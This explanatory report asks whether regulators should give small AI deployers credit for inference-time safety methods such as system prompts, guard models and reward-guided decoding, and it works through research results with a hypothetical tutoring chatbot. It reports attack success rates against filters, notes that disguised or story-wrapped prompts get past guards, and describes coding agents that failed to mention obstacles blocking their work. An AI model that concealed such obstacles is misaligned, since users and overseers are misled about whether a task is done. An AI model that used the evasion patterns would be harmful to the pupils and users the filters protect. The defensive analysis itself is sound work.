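# Should AI safety rules give small deployers credit for cheap inference-time alignment?

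## The question, the firms and the terms

Inference-time alignment means making an AI system's replies safer while the system runs, without retraining the underlying model. A company might start every conversation with standing instructions, filter requests and replies, or change how the model chooses its words. These methods appeal most to firms that use a language model someone else built and lack the means to alter it.

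Governments are writing safety duties for AI, and some of those duties will apply to small firms. Officials will then have to decide whether a firm that uses a cheap inference-time method, such as a good filter, has met its duty fully, partly or not at all.

### How a model produces a reply

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, plus the software that runs them. Developers train the model by feeding it enormous amounts of text and adjusting the weights whenever it predicts badly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

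Once trained, the model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. Suppose a pupil's text reads "Photosynthesis takes place in the". The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 60% for the start of "chloroplast" and 15% for "leaves". The software picks one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 runs. Engineers call this phase inference, and the model's weights stay fixed throughout it.

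In fine-tuning, a developer trains a finished model further, using examples of good answers or people's ratings of its replies to adjust the weights so that preferred answers become more probable. Much of a commercial chatbot's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from this stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the work as requiring a moderate amount of computing and a great deal of labour. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds that fine-tuning can overwrite knowledge from earlier training and that the owners of closed models restrict access to the weights. Newer techniques that train only a small add-on module have reduced the computing required, the survey notes, but a firm still needs the data and access to the weights.

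A method that acts only at inference time does not change the model's weights, so the model can still say anything it could say before. If somebody deletes the filter, the old behaviour quickly returns. That helps a firm that wants to undo a mistake, but it should make an official cautious, because the protection is part of the product around the model and is lost when the model is used outside that product.

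### Before, during and after generation

Pan and colleagues sort the methods by the moment at which they act.

- Before generation, the deployer changes or inspects what goes in. The commonest tool is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the deployer places ahead of every conversation.
- During generation, software alters the token probabilities or steers the choice among candidate continuations, often with the help of a reward model, a second model that scores text by how good or safe it is.
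- After generation, something checks the finished reply and blocks or rewrites it.

A guard model, usually a smaller model that labels text as allowed or not, can check incoming requests or outgoing replies.

Researchers disagree about what counts as inference-time alignment. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses the term narrowly, for methods that keep the model frozen and change only how tokens are picked. *SDA* (2025), a paper on steering open models, uses it for any adjustment of outputs that leaves the weights unchanged, including through prompts and helper models. The broad sense is more useful for a safety rule because the narrow one would exclude most firms that rent a model, since they have little control over how it picks tokens.

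The survey's label "training-free" is also slightly inaccurate. The main model gets no further training, but someone had to train the guard model or the reward model. A small firm will usually download one, and it then depends on an outside developer's idea of what counts as harmful.

### Firms that deploy models they did not build

A deployer is a firm that uses a model with customers or staff. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of American businesses were using AI in early May 2026. The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and under 20% among those with four or fewer, and use by firms with fewer than 20 staff had not changed significantly since December. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on the same survey, found that 18% of firms used AI in some business function between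 November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Large employers are more likely to use AI, but most businesses are small, so even a low rate among them means many small deployers. The survey counts any business use, including drafting emails, so the number of firms that offer the public a chatbot must be much smaller.

A deployer's safety options depend first on how it gets the model. The table shows the levels of access described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* against the three moments of intervention.

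| How the firm gets the model | Before generation | During generation | After generation | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished app | Wording of requests only | No | Staff can check replies by hand | No |
| Rented through a programming interface | Yes | Only the settings the seller offers | Yes | No |
| Rented, with fine-tuning on offer | Yes | Only the settings the seller offers | Yes | Within the seller's limits |
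| Open weights, on its own or rented hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A programming interface lets one firm's software send requests to another firm's model. The firm renting access writes the instructions and can filter the model's inputs and outputs. It can also log conversations, flag odd activity or switch the service off. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. A firm that runs one controls everything in the table.

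A firm that downloads a model's weights has more control over the model but gets less help keeping it safe. The seller of a rented model may run its own filters and watch for abuse, while a firm with downloaded weights has only the developer's safety training and any safeguards it adds itself. It often can't learn much about that training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) examined what developers of open models publish about their safeguards and found the documentation sparse, with almost nothing on how well the models resist tampering.

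The worked figures from here on are for an invented tutoring firm with twelve staff. Its homework chatbot for teenagers runs an open-weight model on rented hardware and sends 200,000 replies a month. Most questions are about schoolwork, such as quadratic equations or the causes of the First World War. Some pupils will ask about drugs or self-harm, and a few will try to make the chatbot misbehave for fun.

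Two measures describe how well such a firm is doing. The harmful-reply rate is the share of replies, on a stated set of prompts, that break the safety rule. The false-refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the system blocks or refuses. At 200,000 replies a month, a harmful-reply rate of one in 10,000 in live use would mean 20 harmful replies, and a false-refusal rate of 1% would mean nearly 2,000 legitimate requests blocked or refused.

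The tutoring firm is a resource-limited deployer, meaning one that lacks the money, staff or access to retrain and fully evaluate a model. It has the access but not the money or staff. A large bank that rents a closed model can have plenty of money and engineers but be unable to change the weights unless the seller allows it. A subsidy might therefore help the tutoring firm retrain, but it wouldn't help the bank, because it wouldn't give the bank access to the weights.

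### Why regulators struggle to reach them

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) studies a group that overlaps heavily with small deployers. It defines a downstream developer as anyone who modifies a model that another party built, whether by changing its weights or what surrounds it. Its examples include prompting. A firm that uses a model unmodified is a deployer but not a downstream developer. Once the tutoring firm writes a system prompt and adds a filter, it is both.

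Their first difficulty is the number of deployers. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Growth has continued since then. Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's own count of more than 300,000 derivatives of its open Qwen models. This is not a count of firms, since one hobbyist can publish dozens of derivatives, but no inspectorate will visit even a small fraction of the people behind them.

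Downstream developers also vary widely, from lone individuals to multinationals, in finance, health care and many other fields, so a single set of duties will fit few of them well. A firm that adapts a model may not know how its builder made it safe, and may make it less safe without noticing, while the builder cannot foresee every use. Williams and colleagues would therefore put the first legal duties on the builders, though they expect that some downstream developers will eventually need duties of their own.

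They also concede that verifiable cases of concrete harm by downstream developers are surprisingly scarce. This may be partly because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular modification. Still, an official who wants to impose heavy duties on twelve-person companies has little evidence of harm to support them.

### What it means to give credit

A deployer gets credit for a measure when a rule counts it as meeting, or helping to meet, a legal duty. For example, the law could give credit in several ways for a guard model that screens every reply the homework chatbot sends.

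The regulator could publish a list of acceptable measures that includes guard models. The tutoring firm would comply by installing one and keeping a record. It would know from the first day whether it complied, and if the listed measure turned out to be poor, the mistake would be the regulator's.

An exemption removes the duty entirely. Williams and colleagues mention one possible test, which is to apply the rule only to firms above a certain number of employees. A headcount exemption gives credit for alignment only if the firm must also run a filter to qualify. Otherwise, a twelve-person firm with no filter gets the same relief as one with an excellent filter.

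A legal defence applies after something has gone wrong. If a family sues, the firm can cite its guard model as evidence that it took reasonable care, but nobody knows how much that evidence will count until a court rules. Williams and colleagues observe that voluntary government guidance may influence what courts regard as reasonable care, so this kind of credit can also arise without new legislation.

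Or an outside body could test the system and issue a certificate that the regulator accepts. Someone has then at least examined the product, but the firm pays for the test, and the certificate is only as reliable as that test.

Credit would often have to be partial. Williams and colleagues consider duties for downstream developers that include registration, documentation, testing, safeguards, incident reporting and internal policies. A guard model could plausibly satisfy the duty to have safeguards. It would not satisfy the duty to report incidents, although its logs might make reporting easier.

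### Evasion and false assurance

The best argument for giving credit concerns what small firms do when they cannot comply. Williams and colleagues expect high compliance costs to keep some firms out of the market and drive others from it. They expect still others to ignore the rule because they lack the resources to follow it or doubt that anyone will enforce it. This last group matters most for safety. If the law demands retraining and a full evaluation, and the tutoring firm carries on without either, it has no legal reason to install the filter it could have afforded, and its pupils use the model without one. Forcing such firms to retrain might even make their models less safe, since research that Williams and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safety training. If thousands of firms must also each produce a safety case (a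 structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its setting), qualified people run short and regulators read each one less carefully. These are all predictions about how firms and regulators are likely to behave. Williams and colleagues did not measure exit or evasion, so the strength of the argument depends on how common those responses turn out to be.

The danger of giving credit is that the law will endorse protection that doesn't exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, yet vulnerable to some attacks. It warns that the existence of effective safeguards "does not, on its own, ensure safety", because firms adopt and implement them so differently. Inference-time alignment also covers methods of very unequal strength. Pan and colleagues ran 500 adversarial prompts against a small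 Llama 2 model fitted with one method at a time. A method that relied on a system prompt and three worked examples stopped 66.6% of the attacks, while two others stopped about 98%. A rule that credited "inference-time alignment" as such would treat all three alike. The test used one old, small model, and the exact figures will not carry over to current ones, but nothing suggests that the gap between good and bad methods has closed. Credit also gives firms legal cover, which leaves them less reason to keep looking for failures, and a school that sees an approval may stop supervising. If a regulator lists one popular filter, thousands of products may come to share the same weakness, and a pupil who finds it in the homework chatbot can post instructions for exploiting it.

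## Prompts and filters: how they work and how well

A firm that cannot change a model's weights can still write a system prompt, add worked examples, use software to rewrite a customer's request, or run a guard model over requests and replies. Researchers have tested all of these methods, but much of the testing measured style or general helpfulness, so an official reading a firm's evidence has to check whether it concerns safety.

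### System prompts

When a pupil sends a message, the tutoring firm's software joins the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new message, in that order, with markers to show who wrote each part. The model uses all of this text to pick each token. Suppose the system prompt includes the line "If a pupil mentions self-harm, give the helpline number and suggest talking to a trusted adult". After a worrying message, that line makes some replies more likely and others less.

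An instruction in a prompt works only as well as the model follows instructions, which depends on how the developer trained it. The instruction doesn't make any reply impossible, whereas ordinary software that blocks a web address blocks it every time. The firm has to test how well the model follows the instruction.

Pan and colleagues describe several refinements. A deployer can wrap every customer message in a reminder to answer responsibly, or state that safety takes priority over helpfulness and illustrate this with a few examples. It can also use different safety settings for different users, so that the tutoring firm could give teachers franker answers about drug education than it gives thirteen-year-olds.

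Large developers also use instructions for safety. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which carry out long tasks such as programming on a user's behalf. In two of the company's tests, they failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. Such omissions could lead a user to believe the job is finished. OpenAI's safety report on the models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers them under the heading "Blocker Deception", and Mowshowitz (2026) lists them among the main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of that report. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

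OpenAI could have retrained these models but still relied partly on written instructions, which suggests that prompts are more than a substitute for firms that can't afford retraining. But the fault is still in the weights, so a firm that uses GPT-6.2 outside Codex must write its own instructions or accept more frequent omissions. Any credit for the fix should therefore go to Codex, not to every product built on the same model.

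### Worked examples in the prompt

A deployer can also place a few sample questions with good answers ahead of the real conversation, and the model tends to continue in the same manner. Researchers call this in-context alignment. They have mostly tested it on base models, which have been through the first stage of training but no fine-tuning. These models often repeat a question or invent new ones instead of answering it.

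The best-known version is URIAL, a method Lin, Ravichander and colleagues introduced in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (December 2023). To see how much fine-tuning changes a model, they took replies from the fine-tuned version of a small Llama 2 model and checked how the base model ranked each token, given the text before it. On average, the base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The differences fell mostly on words of style and caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". The researchers reasoned that if fine-tuning mainly teaches a manner of speaking, a few examples of that manner might do the same job.

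URIAL's prompt is a system prompt and three sample exchanges, 1,011 tokens in all. The sample answers open warmly, set out numbered points and close with a summary. One responds to a question about torturing a friend who stole money, and it explains the ethical problem and offers constructive advice rather than only refusing. Because the prompt never changes, the software can process it once and reuse the result.

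Lin and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 requests, using OpenAI's models to score each reply from 1 to 5. The base version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, averaged 4.63 with URIAL, against 4.44 for the version its developer had fine-tuned. For safety, measured on 200 hostile requests, the small Llama 2 base model scored 1.57 with no examples and 1.97 with ordinary ones. URIAL's three examples raised that to 4.29, and eight examples raised it to 4.97, close to the fine-tuned version's 5.00, though the replies became slightly less helpful. A prompt alone can therefore make a model with no safety training much safer, if the examples are chosen carefully. Against the tougher prompts in Pan and colleagues' test, a method built the same way stopped only two-thirds of attacks.

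Lin and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can make a model too cautious. The large fine-tuned Llama 2 model refused a harmless request to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

Five months later, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on more models. It used MT-Bench, an established test that asks a question and then a follow-up, with GPT-4 scoring each answer out of 10. The table gives some of the results.

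| Model | First question, URIAL | First question, fine-tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, first version | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat fine-tuning only on the first question, and only with the top two models, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their own study. For every other model Zhao and colleagues tested, the fine-tuned version did better on both questions. The small Llama 3 model averaged 5.75 across the two questions with URIAL and 7.86 after fine-tuning. The original finding was probably right for the top two models, but it did not generalise to the others.

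Zhao and colleagues found that URIAL worked as well as it did partly because Lin and colleagues had set the software to always take the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. With that setting, a later Mistral base model scored 6.61 on the first question with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Keeping the examples but removing the written rules hardly changed that model's scores. Rules in a system prompt may still be useful in other cases, since a base model hasn't been trained to follow them and the test wasn't about safety.

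Adding more good examples helped, but the gains levelled off after somewhere between 10 and 30. Bad examples did harm. Moving each answer in a six-example prompt to the next question cut the Llama 3.1 8B base model's score from 7.81 to 2.13. A firm can therefore break a working product by editing its prompt carelessly.

They also gave prompting and fine-tuning the same data, from three examples up to 4,000. With high-quality examples, the two methods did almost equally well on the first question, but fine-tuning was clearly better on the follow-up. So for a firm with only a handful of good examples and a product that answers single questions, prompting may be about as good as training. The result is less encouraging for the tutoring firm, because a homework chatbot holds conversations.

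In practice, the firm would download a model that its developer had already fine-tuned, then add examples to the prompt. Neither study measures how much safety the examples would add to such a model. URIAL's safety scores come from models without that fine-tuning, so they are not direct evidence that the firm's product is safe.

### Rewriting the request

Another method uses a helper model to rewrite each customer's request before the main model receives it, perhaps to clarify its meaning or to add a principle the answer should respect. Pan and colleagues describe systems that paraphrase questions into wording the main model handles better, and others that look up relevant rules and insert them.

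*Aligning LLMs on a Budget* (Nakamura, Mahmud and colleagues, August 2025) is one of the few studies that set out to make inference-time alignment affordable. It presents a method called heuristic-guided inference-time alignment (HIA).

1. The deployer sets a target for the reply, such as a particular level of detail.
2. A helper model writes 128 versions of the customer's request.
3. Small scoring models estimate, from each rewritten request and the name of the main model, how close the reply would come to the target. They do this before any reply exists.
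4. The main model answers only the most promising version.

The last step saves computation because the usual alternative is to generate many full replies and keep the best. In the simplest test, with a single target, the method produced a reply that exactly met the target 31% of the time, compared with 24% when one of the 128 rewrites was picked at random and about 22% when the request was left unchanged. Each figure comes from three sets of 100 prompts, and results varied by several points between sets, so the gain is real but modest. With political leaning as the target and a more elaborate search, the scoring models made results worse. When a reply had to meet three targets at once, every method succeeded less than 3% of the time.

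HIA is also a poor fit for a small firm. In the experiments, the helper was the same large model that wrote the replies, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. At 128 rewrites per reply, a firm sending 200,000 replies a month would generate 25.6 million rewrites. Nakamura and colleagues reasonably expect deployers to pair a cheaper helper with an expensive rented model. But someone must still train the scoring models, and theirs took roughly 100,000 to 200,000 samples per target.

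HIA's experiments tested verbosity, complexity, coherence and political leaning, none of which concerns harm, and they assumed that the main model never refuses. Rewriting prompts may prove useful for safety, but these results can't support a claim for credit. Rewriting also carries a risk that filters don't, because it can change a question without the user knowing. For example, a history pupil who asks a blunt question about a massacre may get an answer to a gentler one.

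### Guard models

A guard model labels text without influencing how the reply is written. Ordinary software then uses the label to block the text, let it through or send it to a person. A deployer can place one guard on incoming requests, which saves the cost of answering those it blocks, and another on finished replies, to check what the customer would read. Most guards calculate a score, and the deployer or the guard's developer sets the threshold at which the software blocks text. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful text but also more harmless text.

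*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a recent open guard. Its developers wrote a detailed policy, which they call a constitution, and used it to decide what training examples to create. They paired harmful examples with harmless ones close to the boundary. These harmless examples matter most for the tutoring firm, because the guard should allow a chemistry question about why some compounds explode but block a request for a recipe. In use, the guard returns only a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" and the highest-scoring policy category.

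Developers set such a guard's policy when they train it. The tutoring firm may have other rules, for example that the chatbot should never discuss a pupil's diet or write a graded essay for a pupil, and a downloaded guard is unlikely to cover them. The firm can instead give a general-purpose model its written policy and ask whether each reply complies. It can then change the policy by editing a document. This method is slower and more expensive than using a trained guard, because the model usually reasons in writing before it decides, while the guard outputs little more than a label. *Exstill* (2026), which reviews how large developers screen live traffic, reports that OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose what its own reasoning-based checker will examine. OpenAI sometimes runs that checker in the background to avoid delay. A background check may finish after the customer has read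 the reply, so it is closer to monitoring than to filtering.

Anthropic has published the most detailed results from a working product. Its constitutional classifiers are two filters, one for requests and one for replies. The company writes down what is allowed and what isn't, has a model generate training examples from that document, and trains the filters on them. *Exstill* gives the figures for the first version. On 10,000 artificially generated attempts to make Claude break its rules, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of real users by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

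*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) bases its cost figure on 1,000 exchanges drawn at random from Claude's live traffic. It counts the tokens that each guard would have to read and write for them. A guard has to read everything it checks, so its cost depends mainly on its size and on how much of the traffic it handles.

Anthropic's next version reduced both. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) adds a probe, a very small classifier that works from the main model's internal calculations and needs almost no extra computing. The probe handles most traffic, and a separate small guard model examines what looks suspicious. On exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the combination could resist attacks better than the guard model alone while using a hundredth of the computing. According to *Exstill*, Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to computing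 in live use, and over a month it refused 0.05% of harmless queries. At the tutoring firm's volume, the first version would add about 760 refusals a month and the later version about 100.

The tutoring firm can't assume it would get the same results, because Anthropic built the guards for its own models, with its own data and staff. A probe needs access to the model's internal calculations, which a firm that rents a model doesn't have. A firm running open weights has that access but would need someone to train the probe. The published figures are best read as what a well-funded developer can achieve, and a small firm with a downloaded guard should expect worse results until a test shows otherwise.

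### What a filter does to 200,000 replies

Suppose the tutoring firm puts a guard on finished replies. The model drafts 200,000 replies a month, of which 0.5%, or 1,000, are harmful. The guard catches 90% of the harmful drafts, so 100 reach pupils. It also wrongly blocks 1% of the 199,000 good drafts, or 1,990.

In general, if N is the number of drafts, h the share that are harmful, c the share of harmful drafts the guard catches and f the false-alarm rate, then:

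- harmful replies sent = N × h × (1 − c)
- good replies blocked = N × (1 − h) × f

The table varies the invented figures one case at a time.

| Case | Harmful drafts | Caught | False alarms | Harmful replies sent | Good replies blocked | Blocked drafts that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5% | 90% | 1% | 100 | 1,990 | 31% |
| Stricter threshold | 0.5% | 97% | 3% | 30 | 5,970 | 14% |
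| More accurate guard | 0.5% | 90% | 0.1% | 100 | 199 | 82% |
| Safer model | 0.05% | 90% | 1% | 10 | 1,999 | 4% |

In the starting case, the filter cuts harmful replies by 90%, but more than two-thirds of the drafts it blocks are harmless because harmful drafts are rare. With a safer model, an even larger share of the blocked drafts is harmless, because the model produces fewer harmful drafts while the filter wrongly blocks about as many harmless ones. A student whose biology homework questions are repeatedly refused may well switch to a chatbot with no filter.

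The stricter threshold shows why a catch rate means little by itself. Any firm can report 97% if it is willing to block thousands of good replies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* sets every system to refuse the same share of ordinary traffic, 0.1% on a public collection of chatbot conversations, before comparing how many attacks succeed. An official choosing between two guards could ask for the same comparison.

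Adding a second guard helps less than it would if the two made their mistakes independently, because a request that gets past one often gets past the other. With independent mistakes, a guard on requests that also caught 90% would leave only 10 harmful replies. In the worst case, both guards miss the same 100. False alarms could also double to 3,980. A good system prompt combines better with a filter because it reduces the number of harmful drafts without blocking anything, although it can make the model more likely to refuse.

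### Long conversations and unfamiliar prompts

Prompts seem to become less effective as a conversation goes on. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4's base model with URIAL scored 7.96 on the first question but 5.04 on the follow-up, while the fine-tuned GPT-4 held steady. Lin and colleagues had maintained that URIAL could handle several turns, but they supported this with a case study. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the scores dropped because each example in the prompt showed only one question and one answer. Adding examples with a follow-up raised the Llama 3.1 8B base model's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, and selecting better examples raised it to 6.71, still below the fine-tuned version's 7.73.

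This is thin evidence for a claim about safety in long conversations, because it covers only two turns and measures general quality. A pupil revising for an exam might send thirty messages. There are other reasons to expect trouble, though. As the conversation grows, the system prompt makes up less of the text the model works from. Pan and colleagues warn that very long inputs can cause a model's replies to drift from the intended meaning. They also point out that a model can take in only so much text at once, 4,096 tokens for one Llama 2 model. Newer models accept far more, but once a conversation exceeds the limit, the software has to drop something, and a careless design could drop the system prompt. The tutoring firm can guard against that by resending the instructions with every message, and it should test safety on the twentieth message as well as the first.

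Guards have a different weakness, in that their accuracy depends heavily on the kind of prompt. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found this when it combined a guard with a prompt. In its simpler design, an open guard model with four billion weights labels each request. If the label is unsafe, the software refuses. Otherwise, the software puts a short report of about 28 tokens before the request, giving the guard's label and any risk categories, and the main model answers with both in its context. The design suits borderline questions, such as a pupil asking how a drug affects the brain, because the model can still answer with care.

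They tried it on several models against five families of hostile prompts. With one family, the attack success rate fell from 75% to 14% on DeepSeek-R1 and from 82% to 20% on Qwen3-Thinking, both reasoning models. With a different family, the rate on Qwen3-Thinking fell only from 100% to 69%. Both Qwen3-Thinking tests used the same guard and protected model, so the difference came from the prompts. Xu and colleagues found that the guard did best on prompts that followed a reusable pattern and worse on those whose wording hid their purpose. They didn't establish whether the guard had been trained on similar prompts, but the effect on a deployer is the same either way. If the tutoring firm's filter caught 31% of harmful drafts instead of the expected 90%, pupils would receive 690 of them a month rather than 100.

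The success rates slightly overstate the remaining danger. A separate model scored the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5, and in the difficult Qwen3-Thinking case the average score fell from 2.26 to 1.34, so many of the attacks that still counted as successful produced little of use. A more thorough design, in which a larger model investigates each request in several steps and writes a report of about 300 tokens, brought the 82% down to 7% but the 100% only to 54%. All of these tests used hostile prompts, so they don't measure how many ordinary pupils either design would turn away.

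In one of the failures Xu and colleagues examined, the guard classified a request about identity theft as safe, apparently because the request used classroom vocabulary. This matters for the tutoring firm because nearly everything a homework chatbot receives uses that vocabulary. Some users will also deliberately try to defeat whatever protection a firm installs, and even in the strongest results above, a few of them succeed. The tutoring firm therefore can't infer much from a guard's published score until somebody has tested the guard on a sample of the firm's own pupils' conversations, including harmless ones.

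## Methods that change how the model picks each word

A guard can block a bad reply, but the pupil then gets nothing useful. Other methods are meant to get a better reply from the same model, by influencing its choice of each token or by having it write several replies and keeping one.

### What each method needs from the model

These methods differ in how far the firm's software must reach into the model.

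| Method | What the software must do | Possible with a rented model? |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Request several complete replies and score them | Yes |
| Reward-guided decoding | Read and change token probabilities at every step | Only if the seller allows it |
| Score mixing | Read and combine the token probabilities of two models | Only if the seller allows it |
| Activation steering | Read and change the model's internal calculations | No |

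The tutoring firm, with its open weights, could in principle use all four.

*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) adds a fifth method, which changes the numbers that represent the customer's words inside the model. The software makes small random changes to those numbers, sends the model's replies to OpenAI's moderation service for a harm score, and then adjusts the numbers in whichever direction lowers the score. This removed nearly every reply that the service had flagged. But the same service both guided the changes and counted the failures, so the result mainly shows that the method can lower that service's scores.

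### Choosing the best of several replies

In best-of-N, the model writes N replies to the same request, a reward model scores each one, and the customer sees only the highest-scoring reply. The replies differ because the software draws tokens at random.

Using a reward model to choose among drafts can only work if at least one draft is good. Suppose the model answers a question safely 10% of the time. Twenty independent drafts will include at least one safe reply with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the model answers safely only 1% of the time, the probability drops to 18%. The reward model must then score a safe draft highest.

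Best-of-N and the other reward-guided methods all approximate the same target:

Q(y) = P(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Here y is a complete reply to a given request, and P(y) is the probability that the unaltered model would write it. The reward model's score for the reply is r(y), and exp is the exponential function. The positive number β controls how strongly the scores count. Z is the sum of P(y) × exp(r(y) / β) over all possible replies, and dividing by Z makes the new probabilities, Q(y), add up to 1.

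If three equally likely replies have scores of 3, 2 and 1, setting β to 1 changes their probabilities to about 67%, 24% and 9%. With β at 10, they are about 37%, 33% and 30%, close to the original one third each. The formula maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for straying from the original model, and β sets the size of the penalty. Developers want this penalty because reward models make mistakes, and optimizing too hard for high scores will produce replies that score well without being good.

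Reward-guided decoding applies the same idea one token at a time, raising the probability of tokens that lead towards a high reward. The software has to guess the reward from an unfinished reply, because an exact calculation would have to average over every possible continuation, which is infeasible. A reply that begins "Some people take these tablets to", for example, could become a warning or harmful instructions.

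### Putting a price on harm

A single reward score mixes helpfulness with safety, and somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, propose a way to calculate that trade-off. Their method, LARA, uses one model to score how helpful a reply is and another to score its harm cost. The combined score is

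combined score = helpfulness − λ × harm cost

where λ, which is never negative, is the price of a unit of harm. Suppose a pupil asks how to stay awake all night before an exam. Reply A is thorough but recommends a risky dose of caffeine tablets, reply B offers a short revision plan and advice about sleep, and reply C only says to ask a parent.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Harm cost | Combined score, λ = 0 | Combined score, λ = 1 |
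|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When λ is 0, harm carries no penalty and A scores highest. A and B tie at 0.5, and above that B scores highest. Raising λ doesn't change B's lead over C, because neither is penalized for harm.

To set λ, the deployer first chooses a limit on the average harm cost. The procedure is then fairly simple.

1. The model writes 20 replies to each of 2,000 sample requests.
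2. The two scoring models rate every reply.
3. For a trial value of λ, the software reweights the saved replies using the formula above, with the combined score as the reward, and works out the average harm cost.
4. If the average is over the limit, the software tries a higher λ. If it is under, it tries a lower one.

Raising λ never raises the average harm cost, so the search can keep halving the range of possible values until it finds the smallest λ that meets the limit. Chittepu and colleagues repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of the data, which took about two minutes. They then chose a λ near the top of the results as a safety margin.

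Sometimes no λ can meet the harm limit. On a small Llama model, where lower cost scores mean safer replies, a limit of −4 needed a λ of about 0.6 and a limit of −4.5 needed more than 17. A limit of −5 was impossible because the model's drafts were not safe enough for any way of choosing among them to meet it. The researchers also set a much looser limit, 0.8, for a Qwen model that started out less safe. A firm could therefore truthfully report that it had met its harm limit after choosing the limit to suit its model.

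The main experiment compared best-of-20 using LARA against two safety fine-tuning methods, Safe-RLHF and SafeDPO. Safe-RLHF trains the model against separate helpfulness and harm scores, and SafeDPO is a simpler alternative. All three started from the same small Llama model and answered the same 1,024 test requests. When specialised scoring models judged the replies, Safe-RLHF gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety, while LARA was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. When GPT-4o-mini judged them, Safe-RLHF again came first, and LARA was roughly level with SafeDPO.

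GPT-4o-mini's ratings also barely changed with λ, even when λ was 0. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, which tended to rate helpful replies as harmless too. The correlation between its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings was 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models. That explanation is plausible, but the specialised models may also detect differences in harm that few readers would notice. Human ratings could settle the question, but the study didn't collect any.

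The comparison is fair in its starting model, data and test requests, but not in computing. LARA generated 20 drafts for every answer, while a fine-tuned model generates one. LARA also required training. The researchers trained its reward and cost models on two high-end chips, the same number they used for SafeDPO, while Safe-RLHF took four. A small firm saves on training only if it can download reward and cost models that suit its product.

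LARA limits the average harm across replies. The model can still choose a very helpful reply that is rated as very harmful, and a few terrible replies among thousands of harmless ones barely change the average. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that limits of this kind can miss rare but severe failures. Those failures matter most for the tutoring firm, so it would still need a guard that blocks certain replies whatever their score.

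They also tried three versions of reward-guided decoding. On the small Llama model, with the specialised models as judges, all three made the model safer but less helpful than it was with no safety method. The strongest version used a model trained to predict the eventual reward from an unfinished reply. Of the weaker two, one used scores meant for finished replies, and the other relied on the assumption that every fragment of a good reply was also good.

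### Borrowing judgement from a safer model

In score mixing, a second, safer model runs on the same conversation, and the software blends the two models' probabilities for the next token. Suppose that, after a harmful request, a specialist model gives "Sure" a probability of 60% and "Sorry" 10%, while the safer model gives them 4% and 80%. An equal blend gives "Sure" 32% and "Sorry" 45%. Once a reply begins with an apology, the specialist is much more likely to continue with a refusal.

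Earlier versions needed two models that divide text into the same tokens, which usually means models from the same family. ALIGNBEAM, a method from Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), removes that restriction by converting the safe model's 50 most likely tokens into ordinary text and then into the specialist's tokens. It writes three candidate openings, blending the two models only for the opening tokens, usually the first six. The specialist then finishes all three replies alone, and a small judge model picks the safest.

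Chawla and colleagues tested this on five models with seven or eight billion weights, including medical, financial and mathematical specialists. On AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, the average refusal rate rose from 38.1% to 91.5%. On HarmBench, a similar set, it rose from 25.9% to 76.4%. WildJailbreak's requests hide the harmful part in several sentences of story, and the blending has usually stopped by the time the replies become harmful. On that set, the refusal rate rose only from 19.5% to 21.0%.

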